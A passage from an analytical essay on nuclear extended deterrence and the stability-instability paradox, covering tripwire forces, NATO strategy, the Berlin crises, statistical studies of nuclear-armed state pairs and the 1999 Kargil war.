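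The prediction can fail if either side misjudges the situation. A leader who thinks the patron will tolerate a risk of only 0.05%, when the true figure is 0.8%, will start a crisis expecting to win easily. The leader may then end up in a war with a nuclear power over a prize they would gladly have left alone. Emotions can also change a government's position during the crisis. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that they bring chance into the bargaining in ways that contradict a purely rational account.

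V and S also stand for what a government wants, which may differ from what the country needs. A president may fear losing an election for abandoning an ally, or for losing soldiers in its defense. A patron with many clients may fight for a minor one because the others are watching. Supporters of the model can include all of these motives in S, but S then becomes hard to measure before a crisis. If S can be measured only afterwards, the model can fit almost any outcome.

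### Four ways to strengthen the promise

The remedies change different parts of the calculation. The table starts from the patron that values its client at 50.

| Remedy | Change in the example | Leader's tolerable risk | Patron's tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 0.5, S = 50 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stronger local defence | p falls to 0.3 and q rises to 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Tripwire force | Staying out now costs the patron 30 | 0.3% | 0.35% |
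| Nuclear weapons on the client's soil | A fight carries a higher r | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Damage limitation | The patron's N falls to 1,500 | 0.3% | 0.33% |

Local defence is deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that it will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment means convincing it that, even if it succeeds, the harm it suffers will outweigh its gains. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita uses this distinction to analyse NATO's choices.

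Denial has an unusual advantage under a stalemate because it lowers p and raises q together, making the leader less willing to run risks and the patron more willing. In the example, the patron becomes the more determined side once the leader's chance of winning falls below a third. At 20%, the leader's expected gain is zero even without nuclear risk, so it has no reason to attack even if it doubts the patron's nuclear threat. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, a statistical analysis of 58 cases, offers some historical support for denial. It found that deterrence worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. But denial is expensive, especially for a small client next to a large army, and the leader can respond by bringing more troops.

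**Tripwire forces** are a patron's troops stationed where an attack on the client would kill them. In the strict sense of the term, they are too few to affect the battle. Treaties alone leave governments room to do little when an ally is attacked. According to *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its alliances after 1945, including the right of each NATO member to decide what kind of help was appropriate. Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that a tripwire was meant to involve the outside nuclear powers through "something stronger than a treaty contract".

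The soldiers' deaths would give the patron a reason to fight that does not depend on saving the client. If staying out after their deaths would harm the patron by F, through lost prestige and public anger, its tolerable risk becomes (qS − k + F)/N. The patron is slightly more determined than the leader if F is 30, but if F is 5 its tolerable risk is only 0.1%, and the leader should still prevail.

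*The Truth About Tripwires* argues that F is usually small. The deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 produced no public demand for a wider war, and the United States withdrew from both places. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, and Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Survey respondents did disapprove more of a leader who backed down from a threat if their country's troops had already died. But the one set of experiments that directly tested the effect of forward-deployed troops, by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, found effects that were limited, confined to certain scenarios or absent.

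These cases only loosely resemble an attack on an ally. The troops in Beirut and Mogadishu were keeping the peace in countries that the United States had no treaty to defend, and no foreign army was trying to conquer either one. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the opposite view, that even a small force commits the patron to the ally's defense because nationalism at home makes the force's losses hard to ignore.

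The other objection holds even if F is large. An attacker may overrun the territory before reinforcements arrive and then dig in, which strategists call a fait accompli. Suppose this raises the leader's chance of keeping the territory to 70%. With F still at 30, the patron's tolerable risk is 0.25% and the leader's is 0.5%, so the soldiers' deaths are not enough reason for the patron to fight on. *The Truth About Tripwires* applies this argument to the NATO battalions in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

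According to the article, a substantial American force deterred North Korea from invading the South in 1949, but the small force that remained in 1950 did not. The 1950 case complicates both sides of the argument, because the United States did go to war for South Korea, even though the presence of its troops had not convinced the North that it would.

Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found that American forces on an ally's territory improved deterrence, while forces that were only nearby were associated with more failures of deterrence. They compared locations, so their results cannot show whether the forces worked as a tripwire or by making a quick conquest harder.

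Nuclear weapons on the client's soil raise r, as weapons near the front do for Powell's weak but resolute state. Their commanders would face pressure to fire before an invading army could overrun them. If this pushes the risk of any invasion above 0.3%, the leader in the example should not invade. But the patron will still tolerate a risk of only 0.05%, so it has strong reason to withdraw the weapons in a crisis or control them so tightly that the danger disappears, and a leader who expects this will not be deterred.

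Such weapons can also make a surprise attack more likely. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites where they would be slow to launch. He asked how sure Soviet leaders would have to be that an American attack was coming before they preferred to strike first, and called that probability their "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured against peace. Critical risk concerns the decision to start an all-out nuclear war, while tolerable risk concerns the decision to fight over a client.

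If the Soviet Union would lose 8,000 by striking first and 10,000 by being struck first, its critical risk is 80%. Vulnerable American missiles would hardly change its losses from striking first, because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them on the ground. But they would greatly strengthen an American first strike, and might raise Soviet losses from one to 16,000. The critical risk would then fall to 50%, and Soviet leaders might act on a warning they would previously have ignored. They would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the missiles would be useful mainly to a country that fired first. Ellsberg preferred weapons that could survive an attack but would not greatly strengthen an American first strike, such as Polaris submarine missiles.

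**Damage limitation** is the ability to reduce, without eliminating, the harm that a rival's nuclear retaliation would do. It combines attacks on the rival's nuclear weapons with defences against those that remain, and it lowers the patron's N. To become the more determined side, the patron in the example has to cut N by more than 83% for a client worth 50, but by only about 17% for a client worth 90. Damage limitation may therefore make a nearly believable promise believable, but it can do little for a marginal client unless the patron comes close to escaping the stalemate. A leader that limits damage to itself, whether through a lead in AI or by other means, benefits in the same way. If its N falls to 5,000, its tolerable risk doubles to 0.6%.

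Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, argued that a strong American first-strike capability would deter the Soviet Union from serious provocations short of an attack on the United States. Ellsberg objected that this policy could conflict with deterring a Soviet nuclear attack. A rival that sees its retaliatory force becoming vulnerable has more reason to fire early or build more weapons. Kurita reports that Soviet leaders interpreted such American efforts as preparations for a first strike, and that both countries' attempts at damage limitation fed the arms race. It is less clear whether those efforts ever made a first strike more tempting, since both arsenals eventually became so large.

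### From massive retaliation to flexible response

NATO tried versions of all four remedies. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a strategy of massive retaliation, which threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack to deter even a conventional invasion of Western Europe. This was deterrence purely by punishment, and it cost less than matching the Soviet army. The threat was most believable while the Soviet Union had few means of hitting the United States. Kurita writes that carrying it out became suicidal as Soviet forces grew.

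The political scientist Charles Glaser later sorted the Western replies into three schools, which Kurita summarises. The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability. The military denial school accepted it and wanted the means to fight and win a limited nuclear war. The punitive retaliation school thought both were worrying too much, because even a slight chance of all-out nuclear war, which could start without anyone wanting it, was enough to deter a Soviet invasion. It therefore saw no need for NATO to take special measures to make its first use of nuclear weapons look more rational.

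In the example, a 1% chance of nuclear war would deter a leader with a tolerable risk of 0.3%. However, that chance arises only if the patron enters the war, and at 1% the patron would want to stay out even more than the leader would. The school's argument is strongest for an invasion of West Germany, where American troops and nuclear weapons would have been caught up in the fighting from the first day, and much weaker for a client where the patron has no forces.

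NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, after years of argument among the allies. The strategy called for meeting an attack with conventional forces first. If those failed, NATO could move deliberately to limited nuclear use and, as a last resort, to general nuclear war. Stronger conventional defence lowered the attacker's chance of success. The limited nuclear options divided a threat that lacked credibility into smaller steps, each of which an American president might plausibly take.

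An alliance that can fight for weeks without nuclear weapons makes a quick conquest less likely, but it also lowers the chance that the war turns nuclear, and many Europeans thought this chance kept the peace. They also had reason to dislike a long conventional war or a limited nuclear one, since either would have been fought on their territory while the United States might escape damage. NATO's strategy of flexible response left open exactly when the alliance would use nuclear weapons, so governments with different fears could accept it. Kurita notes that Western strategists never settled the underlying dispute, and that successive strategies drew on both the damage limitation and the military denial schools.

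### West Berlin, 1958–61

The promise to defend West Berlin was the hardest to make believable, because the city lay deep inside East Germany and the Western allies had no prospect of holding it by force. Arms Control Wonk suggests it is only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence from these years was entirely about how to defend the city.

In November 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin and let it become a "free city". Otherwise, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control over the routes into the city. He let the deadline pass, then renewed the demand in June 1961. The Soviet Union is the leader in this example because it was overwhelmingly stronger around Berlin, although the United States had many more nuclear weapons.

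If the Soviet Union has a 95% chance of taking the city, the city is worth 100, and the losses from fighting are 20, the Soviet tolerable risk is 0.75%. The American tolerable risk is below zero, meaning that the United States would not fight for the city even if there were no nuclear danger. To be more determined than the Soviet Union, the United States would have to lose more than 90 by standing aside, which is nearly the value of the city.

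Schelling believed that the garrison created a loss of that size. About 12,000 Western troops were stationed in West Berlin, 7,000 of them American. His answer to what so few could do was "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that the way they died would guarantee that the action could not stop there, and he credited them with holding off the whole Soviet army.

Archives opened since then make this a weaker example of a successful tripwire. According to *The Truth About Tripwires*, neither Khrushchev in these years nor Stalin during the earlier crisis of 1948 intended to invade West Berlin, and Soviet and East German officials did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. They worried about East Germany's economy, its lack of Western recognition and the people leaving through the city. In June 1959 Khrushchev said privately that it was not worth pushing the West "to the wall" at that point.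 If closing the border could solve most of his problem, taking the city might have been worth only 20 more to him. At that value, his expected gain from fighting for it is slightly negative even before counting any nuclear risk.

Western power may still have influenced Soviet and East German decisions. Leaders on the Eastern side considered cutting off access to West Berlin, which would have challenged the Western garrison directly. In August 1961 they instead closed the border between the two halves of the city, leaving the Western troops and their supply routes in place. The Warsaw Pact's military discussions that summer covered how the West would react and whether NATO could be deterred from interfering. Fear of a wider war may well have shaped their choice, but these discussions do not show how much of that fear came from the soldiers in Berlin and how much from American power elsewhere.

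## What the statistics of conflict show

A single crisis such as Berlin can fit several explanations, so some researchers look for patterns across many countries and years. For every pair of states, called a dyad, they record each year whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons and how serious any dispute became. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a course text on these methods, suggests that this design dominates quantitative research on war between states.

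Researchers usually draw their record of clashes between states from the Militarized Interstate Dispute data. Its compilers grade each dispute on a scale from threats, through displays and uses of force, to war, and they record battle deaths in ranges. A dispute usually counts as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The paradox predicts that two nuclear-armed states will have fewer all-out wars and more small disputes than they would have had without nuclear weapons. This is hard to test because nobody can observe, for example, how India and Pakistan would have acted in 1999 if neither had been a nuclear power.

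*No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) compiles such records for 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. Its conflict score combines hostility with battle deaths and is zero in a year without a dispute, as in more than 99% of the observations.

| Nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
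| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs had far more conflict than other pairs, but this comparison is of little use as it stands. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. Bailo and Goldsmith give the example of Tanzania and Turkey, whose peaceful relations are no evidence of how India and Pakistan would behave without nuclear weapons. The nuclear group also includes allies, such as France and Britain, and 25 of its 44 pairs had no conflict. Judging by the averages that Bailo and Goldsmith report for individual pairs, five rivalries account for about 86% of the group's conflict, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter, with less than 2% of the pair-years. A researcher with half a million observations therefore has only a handful that bear directly on the paradox.

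### No wars in 805 pair-years

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states and measured high and low levels of conflict separately. He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped steeply, but risk-taking in less intense disputes increased. He took the two results together as support for the paradox. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely.

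The estimated effect on war was enormous. It implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, according to the 2015 article *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. In a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, a factor of that size corresponds to a coefficient of about −14.8. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets out the counts in Rauchhaus's data:

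| | Pair-years with war | Pair-years without war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

The other pairs were at war in about 0.014% of pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would produce an average of 0.11 wars, with about a 90% chance of none. On these counts alone, one would expect no war between nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons made no difference. Nuclear powers are often great powers with serious quarrels, so the average rate for all pairs may be too low a baseline. But choosing a higher one requires a judgement about how often these particular states would have fought without nuclear weapons.

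Logistic regression chooses the coefficient that makes the observed data most likely. Because no nuclear pair went to war, making the coefficient more negative always improves the fit slightly, so no finite value is best. Statisticians call this problem separation. The software stops at some large negative number, but the data don't determine that number.

In their 2015 article, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reproduced Rauchhaus's results using his data and code. Bell and Miller (2013) reported that a computational error had led him to overestimate the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. They switched to a penalised estimator, which keeps the coefficient finite, and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear ones. They also pointed to other reasons why nuclear powers rarely fight, such as the cost of any war between great powers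 and the long distances between most of them.

The penalty can make nuclear pairs look more prone to war than other pairs, even though no nuclear pair has fought one. In the simplest case, the common version devised by the statistician David Firth amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. This barely changes the war rate for other pairs, but it raises the rate for nuclear pairs from zero to 0.5/806, or 0.06%, which is about four and a half times the rate for the rest. (Beiser-McGrath, using rounded rates, calculates six times.) Bell and Miller's model is more elaborate, but the penalty may have contributed to their finding of no significant difference.

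One can test for an effect without any penalty. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) shows that the most commonly reported significance test can never detect an effect under separation, however strong the pattern, but that a likelihood ratio test works normally. The likelihood ratio test compares how well models with and without a nuclear effect fit the data. Applied to the four counts above, with no control variables, it gives a p-value of about 0.64, so a result this lopsided would be common if nuclear weapons had no effect. Bell and Miller's conclusion about war therefore does not depend on the penalty, at least for the raw counts.

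Nuclear pairs could be considerably more warlike than average and still show no wars in these counts. If a nuclear pair had a 0.37% chance of war each year, 27 times the average rate for other pairs, 805 pair-years would still pass without a war about 5% of the time. The zero also depends on leaving out the fighting at Kargil in 1999, which passed the threshold of 1,000 deaths according to a count that Bailo and Goldsmith cite. Adding it to the table as a war between nuclear powers would give nuclear pairs a war rate of about 0.12% a year, roughly nine times that of other pairs.

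### Smaller disputes and a pair's past

Disputes below the level of war are more common than wars, so researchers have more data on them. Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were more likely than other pairs to clash at low levels. When Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought before it went nuclear, nuclear pairs were no longer more likely to clash at that level.

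Suppose, as an invented example, that two rivals have a dispute in 30% of years both before and after they acquire nuclear weapons, while a typical pair of states has one in 1% of years. The nuclear rivals would have disputes thirty times as often as a typical pair, even though their own rate did not change after they acquired the weapons.

Bailo and Goldsmith accept that this was an improvement but think a larger problem remains. Both studies still include every pair of countries in the world, so Botswana and Costa Rica count for as much as India and Pakistan in estimating what happens without nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of peaceful observations make the non-nuclear world look too calm and the estimates look more precise than they are. Bell and Miller's failure to find a difference is also weaker than evidence that none exists. There are so few active nuclear rivalries that their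 study could have missed a sizeable increase in small clashes.

Kroenig and Trager avoided irrelevant cases by comparing nuclear pairs only with each other. Using the 46 disputes described earlier, they found that a change from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a dispute. Their study is closer to Snyder's claim than most of the others, which record only who has nuclear weapons.

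The size of their estimate calls for caution. Their basic measure counts neighbours as stable once each can reach the other with short-range aircraft, but neighbours have more border disputes whatever weapons they own. Distant rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union came to count as stable a single time, when both had acquired weapons with enough range, and many other things changed in the same years. Control variables can reduce these problems, but with so few nuclear pairs they cannot remove them.

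In the newest test, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier results were mixed because they overlooked indirect conflict, broadly meaning harm to a rival through someone else, such as by arming its enemies. Using a new indicator, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This would fit the version of the paradox in which a stalemate moves violence into third countries. However, Washington and Moscow would probably have backed opposing sides in many of the same places even without nuclear weapons, so the rivals' earlier history matters here as well.

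### A synthetic India and Pakistan

Bailo and Goldsmith's own solution was to build a comparison pair for each rivalry. The method, called synthetic control, starts with a pool of "donor" pairs that had similar levels of conflict but never became jointly nuclear. A computer then searches for a weighted mixture of donors that resembles the real pair as closely as possible before both states had nuclear weapons. If Y is the real pair's conflict score in a given year, and each donor j has a score Yj and a weight wj, the estimated nuclear effect is

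Y − (w1Y1 + w2Y2 + …)

for each year after the pair went nuclear. The weights are zero or positive and add up to one. In this study, the matching used 21 further characteristics, including distance, trade, alliances, military strength and years of peace since the last dispute. Conflict scores were averages over five years.

Only three rivalries had enough data from before they became nuclear. For each, the table lists the donor pairs with the largest weights in the synthetic pair. The error is the typical gap between the real and synthetic pairs before the nuclear date. The table also shows the real pair's ordinary variation over that period for comparison.

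| Pair and date | Largest donors | Error / variation | After the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | 0.64 / 1.75 | Clear rise above the synthetic pair |
| China–India, 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | 1.03 / 1.68 | Close to the synthetic pair, near zero |
| North Korea–United States, 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | 1.20 / 1.89 | Below the synthetic pair |

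Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version drawn from Powell's model. It predicts more conflict when the two sides are unequal in strength and in how much they care about the issue, and less when neither cares much. By their reading, Pakistan cares more about Kashmir than India does, and North Korea's regime has its survival at stake while the United States does not. Both pairs should therefore have become more violent, but only India and Pakistan did. China and India had little at stake along their border after the 1960s, so the lack of an increase there is consistent with the narrower version.

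Bailo and Goldsmith are wary of relying on India and Pakistan, their one positive case. Scholars have written so much about the pair partly because it seems to fit the theory, so finding that it fits adds little. The longer records of three other rivalries, which lack the data for a synthetic comparison, also give only weak support. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union increased after China acquired nuclear weapons in 1964 but subsided after about two decades. For the Soviet–American and Chinese–American pairs, they saw no clear additional jump when the second state got the bomb.

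The India–Pakistan result is also weaker than it looks on the graph because more than half of the synthetic pair consists of Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979 and kept it. The synthetic pair is therefore a good match for the relatively quiet India–Pakistan relationship of the 1980s, but a doubtful guide to what would have happened in the 1990s in Kashmir, where an insurgency had begun before 1990. If the insurgency would have drawn the two countries into clashes even without nuclear weapons, the gap between the real and synthetic pairs overstates the weapons' effect.

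The two negative cases have problems too. The study dates India's acquisition of nuclear weapons to 1988, the same year that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing and largely settled the latest border confrontation. Improved relations could therefore have hidden a nuclear effect. For North Korea, the study has only four years of data after the nuclear date, and the synthetic pair underestimated the level of conflict even before that date. Bailo and Goldsmith argue that later events show no sign of a surge in conflict.

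The score also puts every conflict with at least 1,000 deaths in the top band, so Kargil scores as high for deaths as the larger wars of 1965 and 1971. The five-year average is higher around 1999 than around the two earlier wars because the years before Kargil were also violent, while the earlier wars followed calmer periods. The increase after 1990 therefore reflects more frequent fighting rather than deadlier wars, which is consistent with the paradox's prediction of frequent small clashes.

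### Nuclear powers and states without nuclear weapons

In 2010 an explosion sank the Cheonan, a South Korean warship, during joint exercises with the United States, and killed 46 of its crew. Bailo and Goldsmith write that a North Korean submarine was almost certainly responsible. In their data for North Korea and the United States, the incident appears as a North Korean use of force and an American show of force. It appears with no deaths because all the dead were South Korean. A count of clashes between two nuclear powers can record an attack on one power's client as a minor event.

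To study client states, researchers have to look at pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars in these pairs, while Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict but no increase in war. Bell and Miller also examined whom the nuclear states fought, and concluded that a state with nuclear weapons tends to widen its interests and start disputes with countries it had not fought before. They found little evidence of states using nuclear weapons as protection while attacking stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. They suggested that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, new attacks on Israel or other old enemies would be less of a concern than disputes with new adversaries in the Gulf or the wider Middle East.

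That result may not hold. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, re-examined it and found that it relied heavily on including all pairs of states and on pooling observations from different pairs into one body of data. Under other reasonable choices, the evidence that nuclear weapons deter attacks on their owners remained robust, but the evidence that they embolden their owners did not. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, had reached a similar view from different data, covering all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

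These findings are reasonably consistent if nuclear weapons mainly protect their owners. A nuclear state that feels safe from attack may not start more crises, but a client state and its patron may still find it harder to resist that nuclear state in the crises that do occur.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied demands, backed by a threat of force, that another state change its behaviour or give something up. They found that these demands were no more likely to succeed when they came from nuclear states. They argue that such threats work best when the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little damage to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and using them would severely damage those interests. The finding concerns what nuclear weapons add to a demand, so a state with much stronger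 conventional forces might still coerce a client successfully. Its nuclear weapons might help by keeping the client's patron out, an effect that is harder to detect in the outcome of a single demand.

*Survivability not superiority*, by Higgins et al., describes Matthew Kroenig's study of 26 disputes between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001. Kroenig controlled for each side's conventional strength, second-strike capability and stakes, and found that the state with the superior nuclear arsenal was more likely to win. Higgins et al. call this result "extremely unrobust" and say that it changes under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model.

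With only 26 disputes, the coding of a single case could plausibly change whether Kroenig's result is significant. Suppose, in a much simpler test than his, that every dispute has a winner and that nuclear superiority makes no difference, so each side has an even chance. If the superior side won 19 of the 26, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.03, which most journals would accept as significant. If a historian recoded one of those wins as a loss, it would rise to about 0.08. Berlin could be such a case, because the Western troops stayed but the Wall went up, so either Kennedy or Khrushchev could be coded as the winner. This debate and the one over coercive threats also concern different situations. A state might gain little from nuclear weapons when it makes demands in general, yet gain from a larger arsenal in a rare confrontation with another nuclear power.

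In the study most directly relevant to client states, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) found that states allied with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, and that hosting the ally's nuclear weapons brought no detectable further benefit. The second result agrees with the worked example in which forward-based weapons made a fight more dangerous without making the patron more willing to join it.

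However, patrons choose which allies get weapons or treaties, and those choices can bias the comparison. If the United States sent nuclear weapons mainly to the allies in greatest danger, those allies might have been attacked more often without them, and comparing them with safer allies would hide the benefit. For treaties, the bias could run the other way. If a patron avoids promising to defend countries it expects to be attacked, its allies will look well protected partly because they were at less risk to begin with.

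### Selection and reverse causation

Governments with dangerous enemies also have the strongest reason to acquire nuclear weapons, so hostility may cause both the disputes and the weapons. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons *programmes* were more prone to crises, so at least some of the crises came before the weapons. A researcher who compares nuclear-armed pairs of states with other pairs will then overstate the effect of the bomb.

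Comparing each pair with its own past corrects this, but may overcorrect. Suppose two rivals have a dispute in 10% of years during ordinary times, in 30% of years while one is building the bomb and the other is trying to stop it, and in 20% of years once both are armed. A study that uses the programme years as its baseline will find that nuclear weapons reduced conflict by a third, while one that uses the earlier decades will find that they doubled it. Researchers would need to know what would have happened if the programme had ended without a bomb, and few states that came close to one offer a comparison.

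A different kind of selection affects studies of promises to clients. If 100 governments consider attacking a client, the patron's promise might deter 80 of them. The other 20 might attack because they doubt the promise, and the patron might stay out 15 times. Anyone who studied only those 20 attacks would find that the patron broke its promise three times out of four, even though the promise had prevented most of the attacks. Quiet concessions distort the record in the opposite direction, because the data count the years in which they happen as peaceful.

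The evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong effect among all nuclear-armed rivals, since violence between China and India did not increase in the years the data cover. It does not rule out a moderate increase in small clashes, or an effect limited to rivals with an active territorial dispute. It also does not show that nuclear weapons prevent great wars, because there are too few nuclear pair-years for the absence of such wars to be surprising.

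Most of these studies also count a state as nuclear from when it acquires its first usable weapons, which may be many years before a nuclear stalemate. They therefore include years in which stalemate should have no effect, and will tend to underestimate its effect.

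## India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

The Kargil war of 1999 and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 are the only two direct conventional wars between nuclear-armed states. Most of the statistical support for the paradox also comes from India and Pakistan, so the case for it depends heavily on why Pakistan started the Kargil war and why India kept it small.

### The plan and the infiltration

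The Pakistani army had considered such an operation for about ten years. Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, reports an interview in which Benazir Bhutto, twice Pakistan's prime minister, said the army had shown her a similar plan in 1989 and 1996. Troops would occupy the peaks above Kargil and cut the supply lines to the Siachen Glacier, a barren area of northern Kashmir that India had occupied in 1984. India could dislodge them only by going to war, and the generals were confident that Pakistan's nuclear capability would prevent that. Bhutto said she rejected the plan because Pakistan lacked the diplomatic strength to turn a military success into a political one.

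Bhutto had a motive to present herself as wiser than the generals, but other Pakistanis described the reasoning similarly. Jalil Jilani, a former senior foreign ministry official, told Kapur that the 1998 tests had made Pakistan's leaders more willing to challenge India in Kashmir. The planners also thought India would find the heights extremely hard to retake, and they hoped foreign governments would sympathise with a country facing a stronger and newly nuclear neighbour.

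Wise's master's thesis on the war, *Brinksmanship in the Kargil Heights*, describes how Pakistan exploited both armies' custom of leaving their highest posts in winter because of the weather. Over the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers dressed as Kashmiri militants crossed the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, and moved into empty Indian posts. In February 1999, Prime Ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan met in Lahore and promised to work to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. The intruders eventually held a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. Two shepherds reported them on 3 May.

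Pakistan's government insisted that the intruders were Kashmiri fighters. Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001), in *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, found that retired officers and diplomats repeated this claim in Pakistani newspapers but in confidential interviews generally spoke frankly about the army's role.

### Fighting, signals and American pressure

Many soldiers died in India's first attempts to remove the intruders. India then brought in reinforcements and heavy artillery, and in late May its air force went into combat for the first time since 1971. The army badly needed the extra firepower because infantry climbing bare slopes towards fortified posts were easy targets. But the government ordered its pilots, like its soldiers, to stay on the Indian side of the Line of Control. The pilots had to find small, well-hidden positions at high speed, often on awkward and sometimes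 unsafe routes.

Pakistan also held back, sending neither reinforcements nor air support to its posts as they began to fall. It may have feared a wider war, but sending the air force would also have undermined its claim that the men on the peaks were militants.

The nuclear signals were ambiguous. At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, warned that his country would use any weapon it had to defend its territory. Rajghatta (2002), a newspaper report, says that Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, later wrote that Pakistan's military had deployed nuclear weapons for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief during the war, claimed that its nuclear weapons were not operational, although Wise finds it more plausible that by 1995 Pakistan had a bomb its fighter aircraft could carry. Even if Riedel is right, a deployment explains India's restraint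 only if Indian leaders knew of it and took it seriously. Vajpayee told Kapur that he never expected nuclear use, even if India crossed the Line of Control.

Sharif asked Clinton to stop the fighting and help resolve the Kashmir dispute. Clinton replied that he would help only if Pakistan withdrew to the Line of Control, according to Riedel's account in Firstpost. The two met in Washington on 4 July. According to Outlook India's *Excerpts*, Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and had a statement ready for the evening news blaming Pakistan alone. Sharif agreed to withdraw. In return, Clinton promised to take a personal interest in relations between India and Pakistan, as the Arms Control Association records. India had declined an invitation to join the talks, and White House sources quoted in Open said nobody asked it for concessions.

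The fighting had turned against Pakistan by about 20 June, so it was already losing when Clinton threatened it with isolation. An agreement with Clinton may also have helped Sharif overrule his own army, since Riedel recalled, in a paper reported by Dawn, that it was unclear who was making the decisions in Islamabad. Riedel served Clinton and had some reason to think the intervention decisive. Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, an opinion article, claims instead that India and Pakistan had almost completed a secret peace deal before someone leaked it to the Americans.

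Kapur puts the combined death toll at Kargil above 1,000, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* gives more than 1,000 killed *and wounded* on each side. India officially counts 527 of its own dead. In 2010 the Pakistani army put a list of about 450 dead soldiers on its website, then took it down. The Indian count and the Pakistani list add up to slightly less than 1,000, the usual threshold for a war. The list seems to have left out some paramilitary troops, so the true total may well be higher, but Kargil, one of the most important cases in the statistics, is still very close to the threshold.

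### Why India stayed behind the line

Pakistan sent disguised soldiers into Indian Kashmir in both 1965 and 1999. In 1965 India opened a second front in Punjab within a week of the Pakistani attack that followed. In 1999 it opened no second front, although fighting on easier ground elsewhere would have spared its infantry some bloody assaults. Šumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, who think nuclear weapons have helped keep the peace in South Asia, attribute the difference to the fear of uncontrollable escalation. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* argues that nuclear weapons were critical in preventing full-scale war in 1999 and in the 2001–02 crisis.

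The Indian leaders whom Kapur interviewed told him otherwise. V. P. Malik, the army chief during the war, said that the government kept the army behind the Line of Control mainly to win international support, and would have let it cross if the fighting had gone badly. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, doubted that Pakistan would have answered a crossing with nuclear weapons, because a few Indian bombs could have destroyed the country. But Malik conceded that Pakistan's arsenal had led India to rule out a full-scale conventional war.

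Kapur takes that concession as a sign of honesty. If nuclear weapons had also deterred Indian leaders from crossing the Line of Control, he argues, they would probably have admitted that too. But they were speaking years after a victory, when they risked nothing by saying they would have gone further. Malik recalled that India was confident of winning by early June, whereas Wise writes that it was still far from clear in June whether India could evict the intruders before winter. If Wise is right, India stayed behind the line for some time while it faced a real chance of failure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had no need to cross.

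India's concern for world opinion, another reason for its restraint, was also linked to nuclear weapons. Foreign governments were watching Kashmir so closely partly because both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. By showing restraint, India could present itself as the responsible nuclear power and Pakistan as the reckless one.

### Why Pakistan attacked

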